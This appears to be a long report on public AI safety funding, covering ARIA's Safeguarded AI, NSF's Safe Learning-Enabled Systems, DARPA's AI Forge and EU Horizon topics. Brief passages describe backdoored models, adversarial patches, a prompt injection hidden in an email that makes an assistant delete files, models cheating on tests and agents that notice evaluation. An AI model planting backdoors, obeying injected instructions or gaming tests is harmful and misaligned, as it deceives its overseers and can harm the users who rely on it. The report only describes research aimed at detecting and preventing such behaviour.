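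ARIA opened the call on 20 May 2026 with £20 million. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams", at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one independent "red team". In each sprint, the blue teams spend six weeks building a piece of software and proving that it is secure. The red team, which can see all their work, then has a week to break in. In the eighth week, the blue teams study the attacks and choose a harder target. Each sprint can include up to about £200,000 for computing, which partly replaces scarce experts.

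The agency has since backed eight projects with £22 million, slightly more than it had announced. They range from containing AI agents, which is AI safety by almost any definition, to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The Android work is ordinary cybersecurity, except that AI has made attacks cheaper and more common, so whether it counts as AI safety depends on how broadly one defines protection against misuse.

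The published sums are hard to fit into £59 million. The £14.2 million for tools, the £18 million that Ammann added and the £22 million for cybersecurity come to £54.2 million. If the other theory grants were as large as Oxford's, theory would cost more than £7 million, and the total would exceed £61 million even without the social research and the first applications grants. Some theory grants may be smaller, or ARIA may have awarded less than it announced.

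### Can a specification capture real harm?

A proof shows only that a system is safe within its model and by the standard of its specification. In the grid example, suppose that thousands of rooftop solar panels switch off automatically when the frequency drops by 0.15 Hz, and the people who built the model didn't know. A modest shortfall would become a large one, the batteries couldn't cope, and homes would lose power even though the proof contained no mistake. The specification can also be wrong. If it covered only frequency, an AI that could disconnect customers might keep the frequency perfect by cutting off a hospital.

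ARIA accepts the point, warning in its call that a specification may be incomplete and that the assumed threats may leave out real attacks. Ammann concedes in her letter that getting specifications right for real systems "remains genuinely hard".

One reply is to make models represent uncertainty more accurately. The theory teams are developing languages that can express a range of probabilities where nobody knows the exact figure. If the hourly chance of a large imbalance on the grid could be anywhere from one in a million to one in 100,000, the proof would have to use the higher figure. The yearly risk would then be as high as 8.8 per cent, and the checker would reject the battery rule. This prevents false confidence, but with a very conservative model the checker may reject every useful controller. A range of probabilities also can't account for solar panels that nobody thought to include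 in the model.

The red team and the monitor are meant to catch such omissions. A monitor could detect that the frequency was falling faster than the model allowed, though on a power grid it might have only seconds to act. Ammann also argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so people must examine those especially carefully. She wants better tools for finding hidden assumptions and unusual cases, because people will have to do this work while research moves far faster than they are used to.

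ARIA's most convincing reply is its choice of cybersecurity. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for power stations and water systems as an early test. A rule such as "no message from outside may pass unless its sender is on this list" is easy to write down, and a computer program has far fewer unknowns than a national grid. But an attacker could still trick an employee into giving away the password, and ARIA excludes such tricks, along with configuration mistakes and tampering by suppliers. It cites estimates that the attacks it covers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the total cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of that cost.

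The objection is therefore manageable for well-defined software but much more serious for general-purpose AI. No one knows how to write a formula that separates a chatbot's honest advice from manipulation, or how to model everyone who might act on what it says. ARIA has made the programme more likely to succeed by concentrating on cybersecurity, partly because this meant giving up the more ambitious aim of constraining powerful AI in general.

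The tools may also make AI more capable. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use them in training, because a model can cheat on a set of tests more easily than on a proof that must cover every case. Better proofs would help defenders, but the training could also improve a model's reasoning in other areas. Some of this safety funding may therefore support capability research.

### Speed and the risk to applicants

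ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition after one conversation and a call to the chief executive, which few public funders could do. A conventional funder would probably have completed the review, even if the director expected to reject every applicant. ARIA can also start work quickly. It scheduled just over three months between publishing the cybersecurity call and the first day of research, compared with seven months for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. However, ARIA took more than seven months after the cancelled deadline to settle on a new thesis, and the first cybersecurity teams were due to have only 15 months to work.

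This flexibility had some drawbacks for applicants. Teams with preparatory grants had at least received money for their time, but a hypothetical team of four that spent two months on an unfunded proposal would have lost eight person-months of work. Some applicants may also have been planning a new organisation around the award. Because ARIA stopped before judging the full proposals, nobody can check Dalrymple's prediction that none would have deserved the money. Cancelling was still better than asking teams to wait for a rejection he expected, but cancelling a few months earlier would have spared them most of the work.

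The later call reduces this risk but does not remove it. Blue teams submit a single proposal of at most five pages, and those that missed the first deadline can apply in later rounds. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listed 31 October 2026 as the next cut-off, with decisions due by 30 November. According to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency may make no awards in a round, or may pause or close the call early. Later applicants also have less time for their projects, which must end by November 2027.

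Depending on a few individuals is also risky. In 2026 ARIA changed both its chief executive and the programme's director. Its chair, Matt Clifford, resigned after an MP raised a possible conflict of interest over his new job at Anthropic (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). The tooling teams kept their contracts, funding and objectives when Ammann took over, so existing grants seem safer from a change of leadership than planned ones.

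ARIA also uses rolling calls in Scaling Trust, a separate programme of nearly £50 million led by Alex Obadia. It funds research on how AI agents that act for different people or companies can deal with one another securely. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven tooling projects, including one at Cambridge that hides identifying marks in the movements of robots. Two other teams work on theory, including AI models that learn to give a checkable proof with each answer. ARIA offers between £100,000 and £3 million per team and reviews proposals every quarter. With many smaller grants, a change of plan is less likely to leave every applicant with nothing, as the cancellation of the £18 million award did.

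## US National Science Foundation grants for safe and trustworthy AI

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) changes course far more slowly than ARIA, partly because it often promises university teams money for three or four years at a time. Its main AI safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, held only two funding rounds, in 2023 and 2024, but some of its grants run until late 2027. A learning-enabled system has a component that learned its behaviour from data, such as the vision software in a self-driving car or the model behind a chatbot. NSF tended to choose projects on cars, robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

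### What applicants had to show

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the $20 million total. The negotiations took a year, according to *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Only US universities and non-profit research organisations could apply. Each researcher could join one proposal per deadline and hold at most two of the programme's grants. Each round, NSF offered up to five "Foundation" grants of up to $800,000 over three years and up to four "Synergy" grants of up to $1.5 million over four years. At these maximums, a round would have cost $10 million, the amount NSF had set aside.

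Each proposal needed four sections on safety. A team proposing to study a warehouse robot that learns to move among people, for example, would explain under "Components" why the robot needs a learned vision system. Under "Rationale", the team would define safety for the whole robot in plain English, for instance that it never touches anyone while moving faster than a slow walk. In the "Safety Plan", the team would state its assumptions, such as good lighting, and describe software for measuring how fully the robot meets the definition. Under "Validation", the team would describe tests in simulation and on a prototype. NSF would return a proposal for a Synergy grant without review unless it included experiments on a real learning-enabled system.

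NSF wanted rigorous evidence about the complete system, though not necessarily mathematical proof. It excluded projects that would make a system safer only as a side effect of making it more accurate. Its list of dangerous behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which describes misalignment without using the term, and it welcomed research on the internal workings of AI models. A project on aligning advanced chatbots was therefore eligible.

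Reviewers judged the four sections alongside NSF's two standard criteria. "Intellectual merit" is a project's potential to advance knowledge, and "broader impacts" is its potential to benefit society. In NSF's *Merit Review For a Changing Landscape* (2025), 96 per cent of survey respondents found the first criterion clear, but 53 per cent found the second clear. That difference could hurt safety research, because preventing harm mainly benefits society and may not involve a major scientific discovery.

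Unlike the Alignment Project, NSF gives rejected applicants feedback. They receive the full reviews, without the reviewers' names, and an explanation of the decision. But under rules that NSF introduced in December 2025, an NSF staff member can write one of the two required reviews if the agency can't find enough outside experts. A proposal that combines robotics with psychology, for example, might then get an outside review from only one of those fields.

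### The first 11 projects

NSF announced the first winners on 31 October 2023, five months after the deadline. It funded 11 projects for $10.9 million, an average of about $990,000 each. Judging by NSF's short summaries, six involve robots, vehicles, other autonomous systems or power grids. Three develop general methods for machine learning or control, and two deal with generative AI.

One of the general projects, shared by the University of Michigan, Arizona State University and Ohio State University, uses distributional reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn the highest average reward. Suppose a delivery vehicle can take either of two routes. The first always earns 10 points. The second earns 11 points on 99 trips out of 100, but on the other trip the vehicle crashes and loses 89 points. Both routes average 10 points, so a system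 that tracks only the average would rate them equally, despite the risk of a crash. A distributional system learns how likely each outcome is, so its designers can forbid any route with more than, for example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a large loss.

A University of Pennsylvania project combines reinforcement learning with conformal methods, which put a guaranteed margin of error around a model's predictions. For example, engineers might compare a robot's estimates of its distance from a wall with the true distances on 99 trial runs. They rank the errors and find that the 90th smallest is 0.4 metres. If the next run happens under the same conditions, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so there is at least a 90 per cent chance that it will be 0.4 metres or less. The guarantee holds for any model, however complicated, but fails if conditions change, for example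 if the robot moves to a building with glass walls.

At the University of Virginia, researchers search for rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, then improve the software so it doesn't fail the same way again. The University of Wisconsin-Madison project aims to detect inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. This matters for chatbots as well as cars, since a model can give confident but wrong answers on such inputs.

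Harvard's project is the closest to current worries about advanced AI. Its title refers to a theory of generative AI safety in both the "near and long term", and the researchers are looking for ways to deploy systems like ChatGPT with mathematical assurances that they will behave as intended. The other project on generative AI, at the University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Illinois, develops algorithms to check and enforce safety rules on AI systems that produce sequences, such as text.

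### The second round and what followed

The second deadline was 16 January 2024. If NSF kept to its original total, it had about $9.1 million left to award. One grant whose dates fit this round went to Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, a control engineer at Georgia Tech, and runs from October 2024 to September 2027. It began more than eight months after the deadline, compared with about four months for Arizona State's first-round grant.

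Vamvoudakis's project combines model-free learning, in which a system learns which actions work without modeling its surroundings, with model-based learning, in which a system learns how its surroundings behave and plans accordingly. A model-free drone might need many crashes to learn to fly in the wind, while a model-based drone might crash because its model of the wind was wrong. The project is meant to produce systems that have the strengths of both and withstand extreme events.

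CPS-VO's abstract for *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* repeats parts of NSF's call almost word for word, including a long sentence about the limits of fixed test sets. Applicants often echo a funder's language, so this is not evidence of poor research, but it makes it hard to tell from the abstract how much the call changed the team's plans.

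It is too early to judge the programme by its final reports. The three-year grants from the first round ended in autumn 2026, and their final reports are not due until early 2027. The larger projects will finish later. One joint publication is the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. About 80 people took part, including grant holders, other AI researchers and NSF staff. They set out a research agenda but did not assess what the grants had achieved.

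NSF has since archived the programme, and its web page lists no successor. Researchers who want to continue this work now have to rely mainly on broader calls, apart from NSF's part in AI Forge, which is tied to defence funding. One such call is NSF's *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025), which offers $280 million a year for 400 to 600 projects in 11 areas of computing. None is specifically about AI safety, but several could cover it, including "Robust Intelligence" and a programme on systems that combine computers with physical machinery.

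Future CoRe has much more money, but it is a poor substitute. It limits each project to $1 million, so it could not pay for the largest Synergy projects. NSF also dropped the special review criteria from its general computing call, so applicants no longer have to define what safety means for their system or explain how they will test it. Safety projects also compete with research on faster networks or better databases.

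More recent calls have not filled the gap. In August 2026 NSF opened 12 funding opportunities worth over $1.5 billion. NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026) lists calls in subjects from astronomy to wave-based computing, but none for AI safety. In its announcement, NSF emphasised projects that use AI to make new kinds of science possible. A safety team could still apply to Expeditions in Computing, which funds ambitious long-term research, but it would again compete with proposals from the rest of computer science.

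### TRAILS, fairness and cybersecurity

NSF also funds broader research on trustworthy AI. The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), led by the University of Maryland, was one of seven AI institutes that shared $140 million in 2023. According to TRAILS's *NSF Announces $140 Million Investment In Seven Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, each could receive up to $20 million over five years. One institute could get as much as the entire Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. TRAILS studies how people come to trust AI and how the public can take part in designing and governing it. This work could help prevent serious harm, but most of it is not safety research in the narrow sense.

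NSF's earlier programme with Amazon was less closely related to AI safety and assurance. In 2019 they each committed up to $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI, such as whether a hiring system treats men and women equally.

Cybersecurity is harder to classify. NSF's *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)* offers $60 million a year for about 75 projects. One of its five broad topics is AI, including attacks on AI systems and criminals' use of AI. NSF does not set a budget for each topic, but a fifth of the money would be $12 million a year, more than Safe Learning-Enabled Systems spent in its first round. The full budget is a bad measure of safety funding. Under the older version of the programme, for example, NSF announced $25.4 million for large projects on open-source software, the privacy of vulnerable groups and secure cloud computing.

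| Programme | Funding | AI safety in the narrow sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million over two rounds | Yes, with many projects on autonomous machines |
| TRAILS | Up to $20 million over five years | A small part at most |
| Fairness in AI, with Amazon | Up to $20 million over three years | Mostly not |
| SaTC 2.0 | $60 million a year | Only work on attacks that involve AI |

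The division between safety and security can be awkward for researchers. Suppose an AI assistant deletes a company's files. If an attacker caused this by hiding an instruction in an email, a project to prevent it would fit SaTC 2.0. If the assistant had misunderstood its user, NSF would direct the researchers to another programme, because nobody acted maliciously. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, by contrast, excluded research on defending against attackers. Yet the same safeguard, such as requiring the user's confirmation before any deletion, might prevent the loss in both cases.

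NSF also makes smaller grants through other programmes. *OpenTrustLLM* describes a $300,000 project to build open tools for evaluating the trustworthiness of large language models. NSF funded it through a scheme for open-source software, so a search limited to safety programmes would miss it. NSF also offered planning grants for test beds where researchers could try out AI systems in realistic settings. It presented the test beds as a way to improve safety and security, but they can also support capability research.

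### Did NSF fund the right kind of safety research?

A common worry about broad calls is that researchers use them to continue existing work. Here, that would mean funding established research on robots and reliable machine learning while the risks of the most advanced AI models received little attention. The first round gives this worry some support, since only two of the 11 projects focused on generative AI. The programme's researchers also came mostly from control theory, formal methods or the study of computer-controlled machinery, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*.

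The design of the call probably contributed to the preference for robotics, even if reviewers applied its criteria fairly. Engineers who work on aircraft or robots have for decades defined and tested safety much as NSF required, and can write rules such as "stay two metres from the wall". As with ARIA's specifications, such rules are much harder to write for a chatbot. Synergy applicants also needed a real system to experiment on, which favoured laboratories that already had one.

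Timing may also have mattered. If the negotiations took a year, they began in early 2022, well before the release of ChatGPT that November. Applicants had only three months from the publication of the call to the first deadline, enough to adapt an existing research plan but not much time to enter a new field. They had almost 11 months before the second deadline, so the second round would be a better test of whether NSF attracted new people.

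The robotics projects were about safety. A self-driving car can kill someone, and preventing that is AI safety under any definition that includes failures of existing systems. But these projects may not have needed a special programme, because NSF already funded robotics and computer-controlled machinery elsewhere and some of the teams might have found money there. Projects on the long-term safety of generative AI had fewer obvious alternatives within the agency.

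Cost is another reason to be cautious about the criticism. A $990,000 grant spread over four years provides less than $250,000 a year, often divided between two or three universities. This can pay for students and a share of a professor's time, but not for training a model nearly as powerful as those of the leading companies. University researchers may therefore contribute more by developing general methods that others can apply to large models. Some of the NSF projects could produce such methods, particularly those on unfamiliar inputs and rare failures, although a guarantee for a robot arm may be of little use for a chatbot.

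The main argument for NSF's approach is that it builds an academic base that will outlast any one generation of AI. Grants of three or four years let professors take on doctoral students, who may later teach the subject or join companies and government agencies. Peer review also gives AI safety credibility among scientists who would distrust a fund run by enthusiasts. NSF's governing board concluded in the 2025 review that competition judged by experts is the best way to award research money. But the board oversees the agency it was assessing, and its general preference for peer review is not evidence that the method works well in a new field with few established experts.

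The workshop is better evidence. Its organisers recognised that the grant holders came from a narrow range of fields and invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models to join them. One of the four discussion groups dealt with attacks on chatbots and AI agents, a subject NSF had excluded from the original call. Participants also criticised some habits in their own fields, noting for example that computer vision researchers often test tiny artificial changes to an image, whereas a real car has to cope with rain and fog.

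The participants wanted public funding for this broader agenda, though they stood to benefit from it. So far, NSF has not opened a new safety programme for it. An academic base needs a steady supply of grants, and two rounds can support a doctoral student through graduation but leave no funding for their research as a new professor.

NSF is also testing ways to find unconventional proposals that a panel seeking consensus might reject, and its August 2026 calls allow experiments with different review methods. These efforts might help a researcher with an unusual idea about advanced AI, but only if one of the general calls covers the subject and a program officer is willing to support the idea.

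## US defence funding for AI assurance and the AI Forge programme

AI Forge, which NSF developed with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), is the nearest thing to a successor to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It offers American universities funding for one-year projects on understanding, controlling and protecting advanced AI. Well before the release of ChatGPT, DARPA and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, were already working on the question of when people can rely on an AI system. AI Forge is their most direct attempt so far to involve the leading AI companies.

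### Why a military funder wants assurance

Armed forces can buy AI from the same companies as everyone else, but they need more evidence that it will work. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the June 2026 report that sets the programme's agenda, describes systems that may have to act in life-or-death situations, work faster than people can supervise them, connect securely to old equipment and pass strict certification. An AI office assistant that misreads one document in a thousand may still save its users time, but a single mistake by a system that sorts satellite images for military analysts could contribute to an attack on a hospital.

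AI systems are harder to assure when an enemy is trying to make them fail. Ordinary tests estimate how often a system fails on typical inputs, but an enemy looks for the inputs that cause failures. An image classifier might be wrong on only one in 10,000 pictures, yet if an enemy can find a pattern that causes the error and paint it on every vehicle, the classifier may misidentify all of them.

DARPA also wants assurance because it expects the military to use more AI once commanders trust it. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the programme's launch statement, sets out the hypothesis that this research will speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies. A better-tested system is safer in any given job, but the armed forces may respond by giving AI more dangerous jobs. The overall effect on safety therefore depends partly on how the armed forces use AI, which the researchers don't decide.

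### How a DARPA programme runs

A typical DARPA programme lasts three to five years. Its manager divides the work into phases, sets numerical targets for each and pays several teams to work on the same problem with different methods. A separate group usually runs the tests. Teams that miss their targets may get no money for the next phase.

A hypothetical programme might test detectors for backdoors, which are hidden flaws that an attacker plants in a model during training. Each team builds a detector and runs it on 1,000 models, half of which have a backdoor. For each model, the detector gives a probability that a backdoor is present. The testers then average −ln p over all the models, where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer, so a lower score is better. A detector that always answers 50 per cent scores 0.69. The manager might require 0.35 at the end of the first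 phase, which a detector could reach by giving the correct answer a probability of about 70 per cent every time. A second target of 0.1 would require about 90 per cent. Confident errors raise the score sharply, since giving the correct answer a probability of only 1 per cent adds 4.6 to the total before averaging.

Targets like these make it easy to compare teams and spot failing projects. But a detector can score well on the testers' models and still miss a kind of backdoor that the testers didn't think of.

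The manager's close involvement also affects which types of award DARPA uses. In its call for a current programme on decentralised AI, DARPA offers procurement contracts, cooperative agreements and two kinds of other transaction, but no ordinary grants.

### Four earlier programmes

DARPA's Explainable AI programme began in 2017 and ran for about four years. It aimed to develop models that could explain their decisions in terms users could understand, and it funded psychologists as well as computer scientists. The programme produced an open collection of software. It also found that people generally preferred systems that provided explanations, but that the explanations did not always help people make better decisions.

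Assured Autonomy, which started in 2018, dealt with vehicles and other machines whose software learns from data. An aircraft maker normally completes its safety case before the aircraft enters service. Doing so is not enough for a machine that may encounter conditions unlike its training data, so the teams developed ways to keep checking the evidence during operation. They also produced tools for proving limits on what a neural network can do. NSF later used the programme's term "learning-enabled" for the systems in its own safety programme.

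DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme ran from about 2020 to 2024. Its researchers studied inputs that attackers design to fool a model, such as a printed patch that stops a camera system from recognising a person. Many published defences had soon failed against attacks designed specifically for them, so GARD's most useful legacy is probably its free software for testing defences, including a platform called Armory.

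IARPA launched TrojAI in 2019 to find backdoors in AI models. A model with a backdoor might read road signs correctly but mistake a stop sign with a yellow sticker for a speed limit sign. The US standards agency NIST ran the tests and published thousands of models, some clean and some with backdoors, that other researchers can still use.

These programmes were a small part of a larger effort. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* reports that the agency has invested more than $2 billion in AI since 2018 through a campaign called AI Next. The campaign supported many kinds of AI research, from symbolic reasoning to machine learning, so the total doesn't show how much went to assurance. A later initiative, AI Forward, focuses on trustworthiness.

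DARPA also funds smaller projects. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*, three professors at Maryland and New York University are developing benchmarks for how consistently and securely language models behave. Their $1.8 million award exceeds the maximum grant in AI Forge's first round.

### From a workshop to 15 research challenges

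The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA-led programme on these subjects, with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST as partners. Outside government, the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* also recommended making AI assurance and security federal research priorities, and named DARPA among the agencies that should explain what they could contribute.

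In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, which DARPA's report does not name, and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA drew on their discussions for the June report, which contains 15 research challenges, five for each of three themes. DARPA plans to revise the list every six months, so commercial progress should be less likely to overtake the agenda, as it overtook ARIA's original plans for Safeguarded AI.

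The first theme is interpretability, which means working out why an AI system behaves as it does. DARPA wants explanations good enough to predict failures. It also wants ways to investigate a system that goes wrong only after many steps, even if the investigator can't see inside the model. Another challenge, only loosely connected to defence, is how people can check scientific results from an AI system with more knowledge than they have.

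DARPA defines the second theme, control, as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". This is broader than AISI's use of the word, because it includes alignment as well as containment. Some of the work would make models recognise when they are uncertain and ask for help. Other projects would limit what an AI agent can do, on the assumption that it can't be trusted. DARPA also wants tests that predict how agents will behave in real use, including agents that can tell when someone is testing them.

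The third theme, adversarial robustness, continues the work of GARD and TrojAI with newer systems. It covers corrupted training data, attackers who use AI to look for weaknesses, and groups of AI agents in which an enemy has taken over one member.

### How universities apply

DARPA began by asking universities what they could offer. Its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), published on 1 June, gave them three weeks to reply and allowed one response from each institution. The University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026) set an earlier deadline of 16 June for staff contributions, which were limited to 250 words on achievements and 250 on facilities.

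DARPA also required universities to state whether they had ever signed a government-related subcontract within 30 days of winning it and, if they hadn't, which rules had delayed them. Universities also had to say whether they could support classified research, although the programme is meant to fund fundamental research, which scientists can normally publish.

On its programme page, DARPA reports nearly 130 responses and treats them as proof of an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. The responses are weak evidence of such demand, because responding committed a university to nothing and not responding might have meant missing a chance at federal money.

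Riverside Research, a non-profit organisation, administers the forum through which universities compete. *About AI Forge*, a guide from GovSignals, which runs the forum's online platform, describes the process. Riverside publishes the call and passes the applications to a Governing Council, which invites some of the teams to a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university, and the teams have 12 months to do the work before they demonstrate their results to the council.

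This differs from an ordinary DARPA programme because a council makes the final choice, the projects are much shorter, and universities work for a non-profit intermediary instead of directly for the agency. It is also unusual for NSF. Granted AI, a company that blogs about research funding, argued that the forum clears universities in advance so that individual projects can avoid full merit review. That probably overstates the change, since GovSignals describes a technical review of both the applications and the pitches, although the council makes the final decision instead of a panel of independent researchers.

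Each university can submit one application per round, on one challenge, with a main text of up to five pages. The one-application limit keeps the number of applications manageable, but it is the same for a university with 20 AI safety researchers as for one with a single specialist. Much of the competition at a large university therefore takes place internally. Researchers who aren't selected can still join another university's team, which doesn't count towards their own university's limit.

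### Money, computing and the sharing of results

In June, DARPA expected projects to cost between $750,000 and $3 million, or more, and planned to fund several a year. The first round capped projects at $1.5 million, including overheads. A university that adds 50 per cent to its direct costs for overheads would have $1 million left for salaries, travel and other research expenses.

The maximum AI Forge award is $1.5 million for one year, while the largest Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants spread the same amount over four years. A university with the maximum AI Forge award could therefore hire experienced researchers and engineers instead of relying mainly on students. The short term makes the award less suitable for training new researchers, because a doctorate usually takes at least four years and the student would need other funding after the first.

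Computing costs don't count towards the ceiling. Teams estimate how much cloud computing or access to commercial models they need, and there is no fixed limit per project. This support may be worth more to some teams than the cash. Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge at DARPA, argued in the launch statement that some research is difficult to do without both the scale of the companies and the depth of university work.

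DARPA intends participants to share what they produce. In its request for information, it told universities unwilling to share intellectual property not to respond. Under the first-round rules, teams should release their work with a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and change the software, including for profit. A hospital or a foreign government could therefore use a tool the Pentagon paid for. The Alignment Project has no such general rule.

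DARPA tells companies that by taking part they can gain credibility in national security, influence how others will verify AI systems and draw on the "brainpower" of leading universities. The agency also planned to show the universities' responses to company representatives who joined the forum. This could help a professor find a partner, but it would also give the companies an early view of research that might later affect their products.

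### The first round and the second agenda

DARPA gives no total budget on its programme page. If it funded ten projects a year at $1.5 million each, they would cost $15 million, not counting computing and administration. That would be more than NSF set aside for each round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but far less than the billions DARPA has put into AI.

DARPA's page lists no winners of the first round. On 26 August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. The round has since closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. If each institution had submitted one application and ten had won, the success rate would have been just under 8 per cent, close to the Alignment Project's.

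The second agenda is shorter, with nine challenges instead of 15, but it adds a fourth theme, AI assurance. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists two challenges under this theme: verifying scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise, and maintaining the case for trusting a system as conditions change. Both closely resemble challenges in the first agenda, where DARPA had placed scientific results under interpretability and evidence for deployment under control. The new theme therefore makes assurance more prominent but adds little new content. A more significant change is a separate challenge on controlling AI systems that carry out research and experiments by themselves.

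The timetable is unclear. GovSignals promised to publish the schedule on 23 October, but on 25 November its site still listed that date as upcoming. The second round may still be on time, since DARPA expects calls only about every six months and the first was in the summer. However, universities that need time to choose their one application have had no public dates to plan around.

### Do military aims narrow the research?

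Only two of the 13 government sponsors that GovSignals lists for AI Forge, NSF and CAISI, are civilian. The others include the Army, the Navy, US Cyber Command and the Pentagon's AI office, which became the Super Intelligence Office in November (Soldier Systems Daily, *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). With so few civilian sponsors, AI Forge could easily neglect risks that matter more to the public than to the armed forces.

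The first agenda is broader than its list of sponsors suggests, since most of its 15 challenges apply almost as much to banks and hospitals as to an air force. The challenges include containing an untrustworthy AI agent and estimating the risk of rare catastrophes, which are central problems in AI safety. The Alignment Project funds research on test awareness, another of DARPA's concerns.

Military priorities are clearer in DARPA's assumptions. One challenge concerns systems that keep learning from new data while in use, which gives an enemy a chance to corrupt them gradually. DARPA holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks and asks researchers to make such systems secure. A civilian funder might also have asked whether some systems should stop learning once they are in use. The definition of control is similarly limited, because a system that faithfully carries out an abusive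 order has executed human intent. None of the 15 challenges is about preventing such misuse by a system's own operators.

The second agenda has a stronger military focus. Three of its four themes now have a guiding question about a "mission". NSF also supports this purpose. Erwin Gianchandani, who leads its technology directorate, predicted that AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security, even though the programme is devoted mainly to safety and assurance.

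DARPA mainly justifies its funding by arguing that companies underfund this work because it has no immediate commercial payoff. The agenda's breadth makes this argument less convincing. Companies that sell AI agents already have a strong reason to stop outsiders from hijacking them, and the leading developers have their own interpretability and alignment teams. The eight companies at the workshop knew best what they were neglecting, but they also stood to gain if the government paid universities to solve their problems.

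The claim is more plausible for work with few private buyers. Few commercial customers need an AI agent that can handle documents at several levels of secrecy without ever carrying information from one level to another, or evidence that would satisfy a military certification officer. Basic research on how models work may also be underfunded, because competitors can copy the results. DARPA would have a better case if it showed what the companies already spend on each challenge.

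The limits on foreign researchers are harder to defend. Only US universities and military academies can apply, and only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. In its June request, DARPA expected to apply the same restriction to all key researchers, but the first-round rules are somewhat looser and allow someone on an H-1B work visa to serve as a technical lead. Every foreign participant, even a permanent resident, still needs a separate justification, must submit identity documents, and must get DARPA's approval before taking part in the pitch.

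Many of the doctoral students and young professors in American computer science departments come from abroad. An assistant professor on a work visa could do the research but, regardless of expertise, could not lead the project or present it on Pitch Day. The Alignment Project, by contrast, accepted applications from abroad.

Some checks are reasonable, because participants may meet intelligence officials, learn which weaknesses worry them and use expensive computing resources. But the projects are unclassified, and the teams are supposed to release their results under open licences, so a hostile government could read most of the output anyway. The restrictions protect the meetings and computers much better than they protect the research, and simpler access rules might have protected the meetings and computers without barring anyone from leading a project.

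Some researchers will choose not to take part in AI Forge. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone video, and Google decided not to renew the contract. A researcher with similar objections would have to rely on NSF's general computing programmes instead.

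## European Union funding for trustworthy and safe AI

The European Union (EU) pays for AI safety mainly through research grants and service contracts. The grants come from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, and most of them support trustworthy AI in a broad sense. The contracts come from the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The contracts are worth much less in total than the grants but deal more directly with severe risks, including biological weapons and loss of control over AI.

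### How Horizon Europe decides what to fund

EU governments and the European Parliament agree a budget for seven years at a time, and Horizon Europe received more than €90 billion for all fields of research. The Commission divides this money through work programmes, which usually cover one or two years and contain many "topics". Each topic describes a problem and the results the Commission expects, with a budget and a likely number of projects. The European Commission (2026) makes the sums in its 2026–27 programme subject to the EU's yearly budget, so the money isn't certain.

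Applicants must answer the topic as written. A team that proposes good work on a related problem will lose marks, whereas the Alignment Project accepted proposals on problems it had not listed. The topic's writers therefore make many of the most important choices. Commission officials draft the topic and national delegates comment on it. For many AI topics, the Commission also plans with the AI, Data and Robotics Association (ADRA), which represents companies and research organisations. The Commission publishes a late draft so that applicants can start early, but its *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2025* warns that only the adopted version has legal force.

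Winning groups are often much larger than the usual minimum of three organisations. In June 2025 the Universidad Politecnica de Valencia (2025) looked for partners on a matchmaking site for a bid on assessing general-purpose AI. Its plan already included separate work packages for publicity and for trials in healthcare, finance and education. Such additions can help a bid meet a topic's many demands, but they leave less money for the central research.

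Outside experts give each proposal a score out of five for scientific excellence, for likely impact and for the quality of the plan. A proposal needs at least 10 points out of 15 to pass, and the Commission funds the highest-scoring ones until the topic's budget runs out. The winners then sign a grant agreement that fixes each partner's tasks and share of the money.

### One topic, from draft to research

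A 2025 EU funding topic on general-purpose AI offered €7 million for two projects. Its text is on the page *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, published by Ideal-ist, a network of national advisers on EU research. Applicants could propose ways to forecast new capabilities, explain the mechanisms behind them, or measure how much a model might help someone carry out a cyberattack or build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The topic was about assessing models, so a team with a new way to train a model to be honest would have needed other funding.

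Among many smaller requirements, projects had to produce sample tests, involve social scientists, set numerical measures of progress and reserve time for joint activities with ADRA. The Commission also expected them to turn an early concept into technology that works in a realistic setting.

The European Commission (2024) included a topic with the same title in a May 2024 draft, a year before it published the call.

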